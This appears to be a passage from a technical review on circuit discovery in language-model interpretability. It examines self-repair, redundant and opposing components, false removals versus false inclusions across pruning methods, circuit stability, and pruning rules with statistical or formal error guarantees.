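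Self-repair also occurs outside this task and in models other than GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

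*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect in several model families by ablating single heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

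Some self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the ablated head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied heads that lower the logit of a token if earlier components already predict it and it has appeared in the text. Ablating the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress, so they lower the correct name's logit by less. Two of them account for 39% of the self-repair on the naming task.

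Normalisation also contributes to self-repair. Before producing logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute an average of up to about 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

Researchers still disagree about how much self-repair comes from dormant backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of it reflects opposition already present in the undamaged model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds a larger role for other components. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, components other than the suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

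This distinction matters for pruning because a suppressing head is active in the normal run, so ablating it alone raises the logit of the correct name, while ablating a dormant backup alone does not. However, McDougall and colleagues warn that methods designed to find only components that help with a task may miss suppressing heads too.

### How serious the problem is

Self-repair may do less harm to circuit discovery than these results suggest. Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit only has to include the right components, not measure their effects exactly. A few components are far more important than the rest, so they should still stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. The main risk is to borderline components, especially if self-repair is much stronger for some than for others.

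Mueller also notes that signals in neural networks usually add up instead of being truly redundant, and knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of two active components that were each sufficient alone. More recently, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found redundancy among three edges shared by many independently discovered circuits for the naming task. In a circuit of only these three edges, removing any one barely changed performance. Removing all three from the larger circuits cut their average accuracy to 52.3%.

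*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for backup circuits and found none. It identified circuits for animacy (whether a noun refers to something alive), removed them from the graph, and ran EAP-IG again on what remained. In all four models, the new circuits had a faithfulness close to zero. This makes a compact second circuit unlikely, but a backup could still be spread over many edges.

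Even if redundancy is uncommon overall, the errors it causes may be systematic. Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, a method that deletes redundant edges will tend to miss the more redundant kinds, and someone comparing many circuits could wrongly conclude that the models do not use them.

### More data makes the deletion more certain

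More data or Malinsky's reversed test can keep a real edge that would be missed in a small sample, but neither helps when the measured effect is actually small.

Suppose ablating a redundant edge alone has an average effect of 0.001 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across sentences, and the tolerance δ is 0.01. With 20 sentences, the standard error is about 0.011, and a reversed test at the 5% level cannot delete the edge whatever the estimate. With 1,000 sentences, the standard error falls to about 0.0016, and the test deletes the edge if the estimate is within about 0.0074 of zero, which it almost certainly will be. The test is then correct that the effect of ablating this edge alone is below δ, but this does not show that the edge has no influence under other conditions.

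This resembles a failure of the faithfulness assumption in causal discovery, as with the birth control pill's cancelling effects on thrombosis. An OR gate can cause a similar failure. If A1 and A2 always carry the same signal, each adds no information about B once the other is known, so the PC algorithm can delete both edges to B.

In a trained network, suppressing heads respond to the signal they oppose, so we should expect some cancellation rather than treat it as chance.

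Being able to ablate several edges together is a major advantage for researchers studying a network, but choosing which ones is difficult. The edges of GPT-2 small form about 67 million pairs, and testing only pairs would still miss a set of three interchangeable edges. For preemption, a researcher can start by ablating a known circuit. Mueller points out that there is no such starting point with two simultaneous causes, and recommends using more varied inputs and activating normally inactive components to see whether this produces the behaviour.

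Another option is to study whole paths. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this to address preemption and non-transitive influence. But it looks for paths in circuits that ACDC has already pruned, so it cannot recover an edge that ACDC deleted from every circuit.

### When adding a real component makes a circuit less faithful

If components can oppose each other, a larger circuit does not always match the model more closely. Suppose a model's logit difference is the sum of contributions from three components. P contributes 3, Q contributes 2 and N contributes −2, so the full model's logit difference is 3.

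| Components in the circuit | Logit difference | Distance from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 |
| P and N | 1 | 2 |
| P and Q | 5 | 2 |
| P, Q and N | 3 | 0 |

All three components are real, but adding only Q or only N to P makes the circuit less faithful, and adding both restores the match. A researcher who starts with P and accepts only additions that improve faithfulness will stop immediately, with a perfect faithfulness score but with Q and N falsely removed.

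Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller version that left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the correct name. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, but it did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets, both circuits had similarly large completeness gaps.

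Circuit faithfulness has no guarantee like Malinsky's Theorem 1, which protects adjustment sets from extra edges when estimating causal effects. Keeping every edge reproduces the model exactly, but a circuit that keeps only some edges can be less faithful than a smaller one it contains, even if every added edge is real.

### Whether an idle backup belongs in the circuit

Leaving out a dormant backup may not be an error. Mueller explains preemption with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock breaks it first, Billy's rock did not cause the break, even though it would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if the name movers produced "Mary" on a particular sentence, the backup heads played no part. McGrath and colleagues raise this question of responsibility without settling it, and suggest that theories of actual causality, which concern what caused a particular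 event, may help.

Ablation can also create behaviour that no normal input would produce. The contribution of normalisation to self-repair looks like a side effect of the ablation, although Rushing and Nanda originally assumed that models were repairing themselves deliberately. They suggest that other apparent self-repair may have similar explanations. Including every component that responds to an ablation could therefore add parts that play no role in normal operation.

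Wang and colleagues use a broader standard. They count a head as necessary if removing it has an effect once some set of other heads has been removed. For every head in their circuit, there is such a set, and removing the head then changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. This fits Zhang and Spirtes's definition of a direct cause, for which an effect under one setting of the other variables is also enough.

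The argument for leaving out backups doesn't apply to an OR gate in which both signals are active. If both rocks hit the bottle together, it would be arbitrary to name one child's throw as the cause and ignore the other's. The argument also doesn't show that a backup is inactive on other inputs. Rushing and Nanda report that backup name movers sometimes copy names on more general text without any ablation, so a head that is inactive on 15 sentence templates may be part of the normal mechanism elsewhere.

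Backups can also matter without ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found compensation after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. The experiment quantized selected heads of Pythia-410M with deliberately poor settings, but those heads remained active, so the compensation was not just a response to zeroing their outputs.

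## Which error circuit discovery makes more often

Redundancy and cancellation can both lead a pruning method to delete real edges, but we can't infer from them how often this happens. To count false removals and false inclusions, researchers need to know the true circuit. Using a circuit found by hand instead tends to exaggerate false inclusions and hide false removals, because people can miss real edges. A method that keeps a missed edge then seems to make a false inclusion, while a method that deletes it seems to make no error.

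### Building a model around a known circuit

One solution is to build the model from the circuit. Tracr, for example, compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. However, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these compiled models look very unlike trained ones, because most of the compiled models' weights and activations are zero and they use only a small part of their capacity.

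Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs and based the last on a simplified version of the naming circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the transformer, and then trained the transformer with three kinds of penalty:

- They ran the program on two inputs and replaced one step's value in the first run with its value from the second. They made the same replacement in the assigned component, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the program's.
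- They replaced the value of a component with no assigned step, and penalised any departure from the correct answer.
- They ran the transformer normally and penalised wrong answers.

Without the penalty, unassigned components can learn to do part of the computation. The 16 main models passed both replacement tests on every validation example, so their circuits are much more certain than any circuit found by hand.

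The training also makes these models easier to analyse than ordinary ones. It penalises the transformer if a backup takes over when an assigned component receives a replacement value, because the output then no longer follows the program. The models should therefore contain little of the redundancy that hides edges in language models, so error counts from them probably understate how many real edges pruning removes in ordinary models.

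The training also determines the circuit's components more firmly than its edges. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, warn that keeping only the edges listed for these models can cut off signals that the listed components normally pass on. They therefore kept every outgoing edge of each circuit component, which gave between 72 and 587 edges in the ten models they used. Some edges that look like false inclusions against the shorter list may thus carry real signals.

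### Missed edges outnumber extra ones

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso, their regression method, with EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main InterpBench models. The listed circuits have between two and eight edges each, or 53 in total. Adding up their results for the 16 models gives these totals, which include fractions because each is an average over three trials:

| | EAP | EAP-IG | CircuitLasso |
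|---|---|---|---|
| Edges kept | 31.0 | 35.3 | 29.7 |
| Real edges kept, out of 53 | 17.3 | 26.7 | 22.7 |
| False inclusions | 13.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| False removals | 35.7 | 26.3 | 30.3 |
| False removals as a share of all errors | 72% | 75% | 81% |

All three methods made far more false removals than false inclusions, and even the best found only about half of the real edges. In each of the nine models whose true circuit has only two edges, EAP-IG found one edge, missed the other, and added no false ones. The false inclusions were concentrated in a few models, and all seven of CircuitLasso's occurred in just two.

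However, these shares depend largely on how many edges each method keeps. False removals minus false inclusions always equals the number of real edges minus the number kept, so a method that keeps 35.3 edges when 53 are real must make 17.7 more false removals than false inclusions. Even if every edge it kept were wrong, false removals would make up 60% of its errors, which is the minimum possible share. The minimum is 63% for EAP and 64% for CircuitLasso. If each method had kept 53 edges, the share would have been exactly 50%, however well it ranked them.

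The share of errors that are false removals is also a misleading measure of quality. When a method keeps fewer edges than there are real edges, a better ranking raises this share, because it reduces both kinds of error by the same number and there are fewer false inclusions to begin with. EAP has the lowest share in the table but missed the most real edges.

Researchers can judge a method's ranking of edges without choosing a circuit size. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), does this for a model trained to follow a known naming circuit. It uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real edge ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. The researcher still has to decide how many edges to keep.

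The right number of edges also depends on the method, because a size that works for one method can cause serious false removals in another. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for copying a sequence of words from the language model Pythia-1.4B. ACDC's circuits gave the right answer 88% of the time, but EAP-IG's circuits of the same size did so only 2% of the time. EAP-IG's accuracy rose to 60% with five times as many edges. Nobody knows the true circuit here, but a circuit with 2% accuracy must lack edges that the task needs.

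### Frequency and cost

On InterpBench at these settings, these methods missed real edges more often than they added false ones. The counts do not show which error is worse. EAP-IG made about three false removals for every false inclusion, so its false inclusions would do more total harm if each were more than about three times as harmful as a false removal.

Yin and colleagues consider false inclusions generally worse than false removals, and they count CircuitLasso's low number of false inclusions as an advantage. Compared with EAP-IG, CircuitLasso made 1.7 fewer false inclusions but 4.0 more false removals. Based on these errors alone, CircuitLasso is better only if a false inclusion is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false removal.

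One possible reason for their view is that, as the paper warns elsewhere, the risk of finding spurious correlations rises sharply when the nodes are features instead of whole components. Their GPT-2 small experiment used 32,768 features per layer, which allows more than a billion edges between two neighbouring layers. A method that wrongly kept one in 100,000 of them would add more than 10,000 false edges. That is a good reason to be strict when searching among features, but it does not show that one false edge does more harm than one missing edge. It also matters little for InterpBench circuits with two to eight edges.

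### Edges that come and go

In ordinary language models, researchers can still check whether a method finds the same edges each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested ACDC on the copying task and found that it did not. In this task, the model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and should continue with "D". They drew the words from four groups, ranging from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the groups. They ran each condition three times, using new words each time.

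They measured the similarity of two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Its average ranged from 0.79 for repeated runs in the smallest model to 0.37 for circuits from different word groups in the largest. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.37 means that 54% of each circuit's edges are also in the other. Even within one condition, between 27% and 79% of edges appeared in only one or two of the three runs, and these percentages were highest in the largest model.

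Even so, when a circuit was tested on data from another run in the same condition, it had between 99.0% and 101.7% of its original accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits implement the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, the circuits for one rule did not transfer to the other.

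The circuits in the copying task are less alike on individual examples, though. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, which is close to what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would match in this way on about 79% of examples by chance. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that two circuits behave the same way on every input.

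The circuit also needs some of the edges that vary between conditions. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three closed at least 99% of the gap. A researcher who kept only the edges found every time would therefore delete many that the circuit needs as a group.

### How much an edge's effect varies

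Some of this instability could come from the measurements. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean for these exact effects and often larger than the mean for EAP's estimates.

To see how this could affect pruning, suppose that an edge's true average effect is 10% above the cutoff. The chance that its measured average falls below the cutoff, so that the method deletes it, is then roughly as follows:

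| Standard deviation across inputs | 20 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Half the mean | 21% | 3% |
| Equal to the mean | 34% | 18% |

More inputs reduce this error quickly for exact effects and more slowly for EAP. They do not correct any consistent error in EAP's estimates.

Méloux and colleagues then resampled the inputs 100 times and ran the EAP methods on each resample. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The average rose to 0.790 when they instead generated new data sets from the same general source. This is surprising because a new data set of the same size should differ from the original at least as much as a resampled one. They suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges, but differences between the experiments may also contribute.

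Some of the circuits in their study are also too small to work. On the naming task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the procedure returned circuits of 3 to 12 edges, which disagreed with the full model on 69–82% of inputs. Differences between such circuits are weak evidence about how stable a working circuit would be.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8. They also propose that future methods penalise edges whose effects vary between inputs. Such a penalty could cause more false removals, because an edge may matter on only some inputs. If an edge has an effect of 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, the standard deviation of its effect is three times the mean, yet the edge may be essential for that tenth.

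### Telling noise from interchangeable edges

An edge that appears in some runs but not others may have a weak effect close to the cutoff, or it may be one of several that can replace each other, like the inputs to an OR gate. Deleting an edge with a negligible effect is harmless, but deleting one of two interchangeable edges leaves out part of the mechanism, so an error count should distinguish the two cases.

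Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence of borderline effects. When they ranked edges by EAP-IG, most of the edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. But an interchangeable edge can also look weak when measured alone, so a low rank does not show whether an edge is borderline or interchangeable.

Larger samples would help distinguish weak edges from interchangeable ones. With more data, the measured effect of a weak but stable edge should stay consistently above or below the cutoff. ACDC may still keep different interchangeable edges in different runs, because the order in which it tests them determines which one it deletes. Researchers could therefore test for interchangeable edges by holding the data fixed and changing only the order.

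Repeated runs can also show whether one edge tends to appear when another is missing. If two unrelated edges each appear in half of the runs, they will appear together in about a quarter of them, while two perfect substitutes will never appear together. Three runs are too few to tell these cases apart, because exactly one of two unrelated edges would appear in every run one time in eight. With 20 runs, this would happen by chance only about once in a million times.

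The most direct test is to ablate the suspected substitutes together in the full model. A large loss would show that they are real substitutes, while a small one could mean either noise or a third substitute. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their evidence is consistent with redundancy within the model, but that only targeted ablation of several circuits could establish it.

In a related test, removing a whole circuit and leaving every other edge in place reduced the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less. The remaining edges therefore could not perform the task alone. If the model contains substitutes, they probably replace parts of the circuit and depend on the rest.

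### How much a missing edge lowers the usual scores

Without a known circuit, researchers usually judge the result by its faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define this for a circuit C and a full model N as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's logit difference. They calculate it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and combine the results into two measures:

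$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is zero for circuits that always match the model.

Missing components affect CPR and CMD differently. In the earlier example, components P, Q and N contribute 3, 2 and −2 to a model's logit difference of 3. A circuit of P and Q has a faithfulness of 5/3, so leaving out N raises CPR but worsens CMD. Leaving out Q as well brings faithfulness back to 1, so the circuit has no CMD penalty at that size.

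Both measures also give little weight to sparse circuits. Because k runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of the weight. If a method's faithfulness at 1% of the edges fell by 0.5 while its other results stayed the same, either measure would change by only about 0.004. A method could therefore miss many important edges in circuits of about this size, which researchers often look for, and still get a good overall score.

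Attribution and mask-learning methods did best in Mueller and colleagues' tests, and a later competition on the same benchmark brought further gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. The benefit from filtering suggests that many unstable components add little to faithfulness, but it does not show that they are false, because a real edge can also add little if it is redundant.

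Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits also does better on new prompts. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence, and performance on new prompts by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For one task, which asks for a later year, they measured how often the answer was correct instead. Among circuits that ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a mask-learning method found in pretrained models, the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

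Most of these losses were small. Each method's average loss was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points, and with 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt. Some disagreement is also expected because KL divergence depends on the whole distribution of answers, while the check on new prompts depends only on the top answer. The type of ablation mattered more. When Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing signals with zeros instead of with signals from other prompts, the more faithful circuit was the worse one in 38–44% of pairs.

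They attribute many of these reversals to the ablation, which gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. To test this, they selected 100 reversals that also occurred on the new prompts and restored some of the ablated signals to their normal values. Faithfulness then favoured the better circuit in 96 cases, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming edges was enough. Some edges outside a circuit may therefore matter because they keep its components working normally, even if they do not carry the answer.

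Their results on InterpBench show more directly that a circuit can score well while missing edges. For one model, EAP-IG returned 30 different circuits, each with as many edges as the reference circuit. At most one can match the reference, so at least 29 lack some of its edges. Yet the 30 circuits agreed with the full model 100% of the time on average, compared with 97.8% for the reference. Some of the missing edges may do nothing, since Geng and colleagues included every outgoing edge of the reference components. And because the circuits are all the same size, each has as many extra edges as missing ones, so we can't tell from this comparison which error affects the score more.

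An average score can also hide edges that matter only for rare inputs. If an edge determines the answer to one prompt in 100, deleting it lowers average accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a random test set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work that searched for difficult inputs and found some on which published circuits diverge from the full model. Such a search can reveal a missing edge that an average would hide, but only if the edge affects the output on some input while the rest of the circuit is working.

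## Pruning rules with an explicit error guarantee

A few proposals replace the usual cutoffs with rules that have a stated error guarantee. These guarantees cover different errors, and some protect real edges from deletion much better than others.

### A test that protects edges already in a circuit

Shi and colleagues' minimality test starts from a finished circuit C and looks for edges that it does not need. For each edge e, they ablate the edge and measure the average absolute change in the task score s:

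$$d(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\big|$$

Here $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without edge $e$, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct answer. Taking the absolute value for each example before averaging ensures that an edge still shows an effect if it raises the score on some examples and lowers it on others.

To find out how large this change would be for a useless edge, they add a random path from input to output, ablate one of the new edges and record the change. They repeat this 10,000 times for circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for those in smaller models. The null hypothesis is that, in over 90% of comparisons, ablating e changes the score by more than ablating a random added edge does. Rejecting it means concluding that e is unnecessary, so a Type I error is a false removal, which is also the error that e-PC limits.

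The random edges determine the tolerance, rather than the researcher. Shi and colleagues present this as an advantage over ACDC, whose threshold has no such justification. But it depends on the assumption that the random paths are useless. If some of them carry real signals, an edge needs a larger effect to be kept, and the test calls more real edges unnecessary. The required effect is fairly large even when the assumption holds. For a circuit of 1,000 edges and 10,000 random comparisons, the corrected test calls an edge unnecessary unless its effect exceeds that of at least about 88.8% of the random edges. It would therefore discard an edge whose effect is larger than that of 85% of them.

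The guarantee also doesn't cover error from the choice of prompts. Shi and colleagues calculate each edge's effect once, on one set of prompts, and treat the result as exact, so the 5% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of random edges. Because the test examines only edges inside the circuit, it cannot restore an edge that an earlier method removed.

### Tests that a circuit can pass for lack of data

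Shi and colleagues also propose what they call an equivalence test, but it works in the opposite direction from the one in e-PC. Let Δ be the circuit's score minus the full model's score on a random example. The null hypothesis is that each outperforms the other about equally often:

$$H_0: \big|\,P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big| < \epsilon$$

They set ε to 0.1. A circuit passes unless the test rejects this hypothesis, so it can pass because there are too few data. For example, a circuit that outperforms the model on 5 of 20 prompts has a p-value of about 0.13 and passes. If it outperforms the model on 25 of 100 prompts, the p-value is about 0.001 and it fails, although the proportion is the same. If the hypotheses were reversed, no circuit could pass on fewer than about 65 prompts, even if it outperformed the model on exactly half of them.

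Shi and colleagues' independence test has the same weakness. Its null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's performance is independent of the full model's. Rejecting this means the circuit has left out information relevant to the task. With a small sample, the test can therefore fail to detect false removals. They acknowledge that they did not study how often either test misses a real difference.

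They applied all three tests to six circuits. Two are compiled from known programs, and people found the other four by hand:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculating a proportion (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in a code description | Fail | Fail | Pass |
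| Naming the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All four circuits failed the equivalence test despite the lack of data. They outperformed the full model on only 3%, 10%, 24% and 7% of examples, in the order of the table. The compiled circuits match their models exactly, so they count as equivalent without a test. The result for the code-description circuit is doubtful. An appendix to the same paper reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from the random ones, which would mean that the circuit fails the minimality test.

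To test the combined effect of the unnecessary edges, Shi and colleagues removed edges in order, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the later-year circuit's edges and about a fifth of the naming circuit's with little change in faithfulness. Judged by faithfulness, these circuits therefore contained many false inclusions, although some of the edges may be redundant parts of the real mechanism. In the naming circuit, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, which they attribute to parts such as the heads that lower the correct name's score.

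Two further tests assume that a circuit fails unless there is enough evidence that it passes. The sufficiency test, for example, requires a circuit to be more faithful than at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The naming and later-year circuits passed this test even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges. Passing shows that a circuit is far better than chance, but it does not limit the false removal or false inclusion of individual edges.

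### A threshold based on retained behaviour

*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* describes in its abstract a statistical threshold for extracting circuits "to control family-wise errors", meaning the chance of making even one Type I error among all the edges. The abstract does not state the null hypothesis, but it criticises earlier methods for admitting "ghost" components that fail under intervention, so the null hypothesis is probably that an edge has no effect. If so, the threshold controls false inclusion, whereas e-PC controls false removal.

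Papernotes' *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (2026), an unofficial summary of the published paper, describes a different rule, with no family-wise test. The researcher chooses how much of the model's behaviour to retain, such as 95%, and a binary search finds the highest score threshold that retains it. On the naming task, this took about 15 evaluations and kept about 750 of 32,491 edges. The method then adds back some edges just below the threshold, because noise in the scores might have wrongly excluded them, and repairs any broken paths. Both steps favour false inclusions over false removals, but only near the cutoff.

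This rule controls the total loss of behaviour on the data used to set the threshold, not the number of wrong edges. The binary search also assumes that larger circuits retain more behaviour. According to the summary, the circuit's loss exceeded the model's by 2.72 with 75 edges and 0.76 with 750 edges, but by 1.14 with 1,500. If adding edges can worsen the fit, a binary search may miss a smaller circuit that meets the target.

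### Keeping only edges that survive resampling

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small changes to the data will not change the circuit. They delete each example with a fixed probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run an ordinary discovery method on the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. Let p be the probability that the method keeps a given edge on such a random subset, and let t be a threshold such as 0.95. The rule has three outcomes:

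- If p is above t, the edge is certified as in the circuit.
- If 1 − p is above t, the edge is certified as out.
- Otherwise, the rule abstains.

The certified circuit leaves out every edge on which the rule abstains, including an edge that the underlying method keeps in 80% of runs. By contrast, e-PC keeps an edge when the evidence is inconclusive.

Many edges may be uncertain in this way. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) found that the EAP-IG scores of 9.1% of GPT-2's edges changed sign across ten subsets of the naming data. Some have negligible effects, but others may matter only on some prompts. If a discovery method keeps one or the other of two interchangeable edges depending on the sample, each might appear in half of the runs, and certification would then leave out both.

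Anani and colleagues state the guarantee for any data set that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Random deletion removes all r changed examples with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and the two data sets then look identical. The edge's inclusion probability can therefore change by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. With the settings used for image models, $t = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the radius r is 1. With the same t, the largest reported radius, 59, requires discarding about 99% of the examples in each run.

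By this reasoning, the formula ensures only that p stays above one half. This is weaker than the theorem, which says that the certified decision itself stays the same. Suppose a discovery method always keeps an edge unless the data contain one particular example. On data without that example, p is 1 and the rule certifies that the edge is in the graph. If that example replaces another one in the data, the method keeps the edge only when random deletion removes the example, so p falls to 0.6 and the rule abstains.

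In GPT-2 small, certification made circuits much smaller without lowering their accuracy. Anani and colleagues varied the circuit size and compared the sizes at which certified and ordinary EAP-IG circuits reached their best accuracy, which was 100% in every case:

| Task | EAP-IG | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 30.0% of edges | 12.9% |
| A harder version of that task | 20.0% | 12.5% |
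| Completing a date with a later year | 4.0% | 1.0% |

These results suggest that EAP-IG's circuits included many edges that weren't needed for accuracy. But Anani and colleagues tuned the certification settings for each task and reported the best ones, which favours their method. Accuracy also doesn't reflect components that change the model's confidence without changing its answer, so we can't tell how many of the missing edges were false inclusions and how many were real.

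In one image model, Anani and colleagues found that circuits for individual classes were 95% accurate on average, compared with 78% for the full model. They tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%. For the class "digital watch", the components that certification left out often responded to hands and wrists. Removing them may give a better watch detector, but if the model does use wrists to recognise watches, leaving those components out of an explanation of the model is a false removal.

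### Guarantees for every input in a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to the pixels of an image. They define two guarantees for a circuit C of a model G:

- *Input robustness* means that the outputs of C and G differ by at most δ for every input in the region, with the ablated components fixed at a chosen value.
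- *Patching robustness* means that, on chosen inputs, the outputs differ by at most δ whatever values the ablated components take from inputs in the region.

The basic algorithm starts from the full network and deletes a component whenever the remaining circuit still meets the condition. Unlike ACDC's threshold, δ limits the circuit's total difference from the full model after every deletion, so the final circuit is also within δ of the full model.

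Hadad and colleagues compared this method with one that checked the same limit only on sampled inputs. They used small image models and treated neurons or convolutional filters as components:

| Data set | Average size, sampled check | Average size, proof | Robust circuits from sampled check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
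| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the circuits from the proof-based method were robust. They were also 2% to 26% larger on average than the circuits pruned on sampled inputs, which suggests that sampled pruning had removed components that mattered on nearby inputs. But proof took about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, compared with a quarter of a second for the sampled check, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software cannot handle the largest models.

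### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues also guarantee that a circuit is small in various senses, which limits false inclusions. They illustrate these with a toy network that takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Six components feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

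Two identical inputs to an XOR gate cancel out, so the network's output is simply $x_2$. A faithful circuit can be minimal at four levels of strictness:

- *Quasi-minimal*: at least one component is essential. The whole network qualifies because removing $v_1$ changes the output, even though $v_6$ does nothing.
- *Locally minimal*: removing any single component breaks the circuit. The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ qualifies, although removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together would do no harm.
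- *Subset-minimal*: removing any component or group of components breaks the circuit. The set $\{v_2, v_4\}$ qualifies.
- *Cardinally minimal*: no faithful circuit has fewer components. Only $\{v_1\}$ qualifies.

The circuits $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_1\}$ are both subset-minimal but share no components. Five of the six components carry a signal in the full network, so a circuit that contains only $v_1$ gives a complete formula for the output but leaves out part of what the network computes. Guaranteeing minimality can therefore require removals that would count as false under the standard of completeness.

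The stricter levels also require more checks. For a graph of 32,491 parts, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 15 checks, a single greedy pass takes 32,491, and repeating the pass until every remaining part is essential could take about a billion.

### When adding parts cannot make a circuit worse

A single greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness condition is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This resembles Malinsky's result that a supergraph gives valid adjustment sets. Ordinary measures of faithfulness are not monotonic, but Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together are monotonic if the region for patching contains the region for inputs and the set of possible activations is closed under concatenation. Closure under concatenation means that if one component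 can take a value on one input and another component can take a value on a different input, the two values together also count as possible.

The proof works because patching robustness covers every possible value of the ablated components, including the normal value a component regains when it is added to the circuit.

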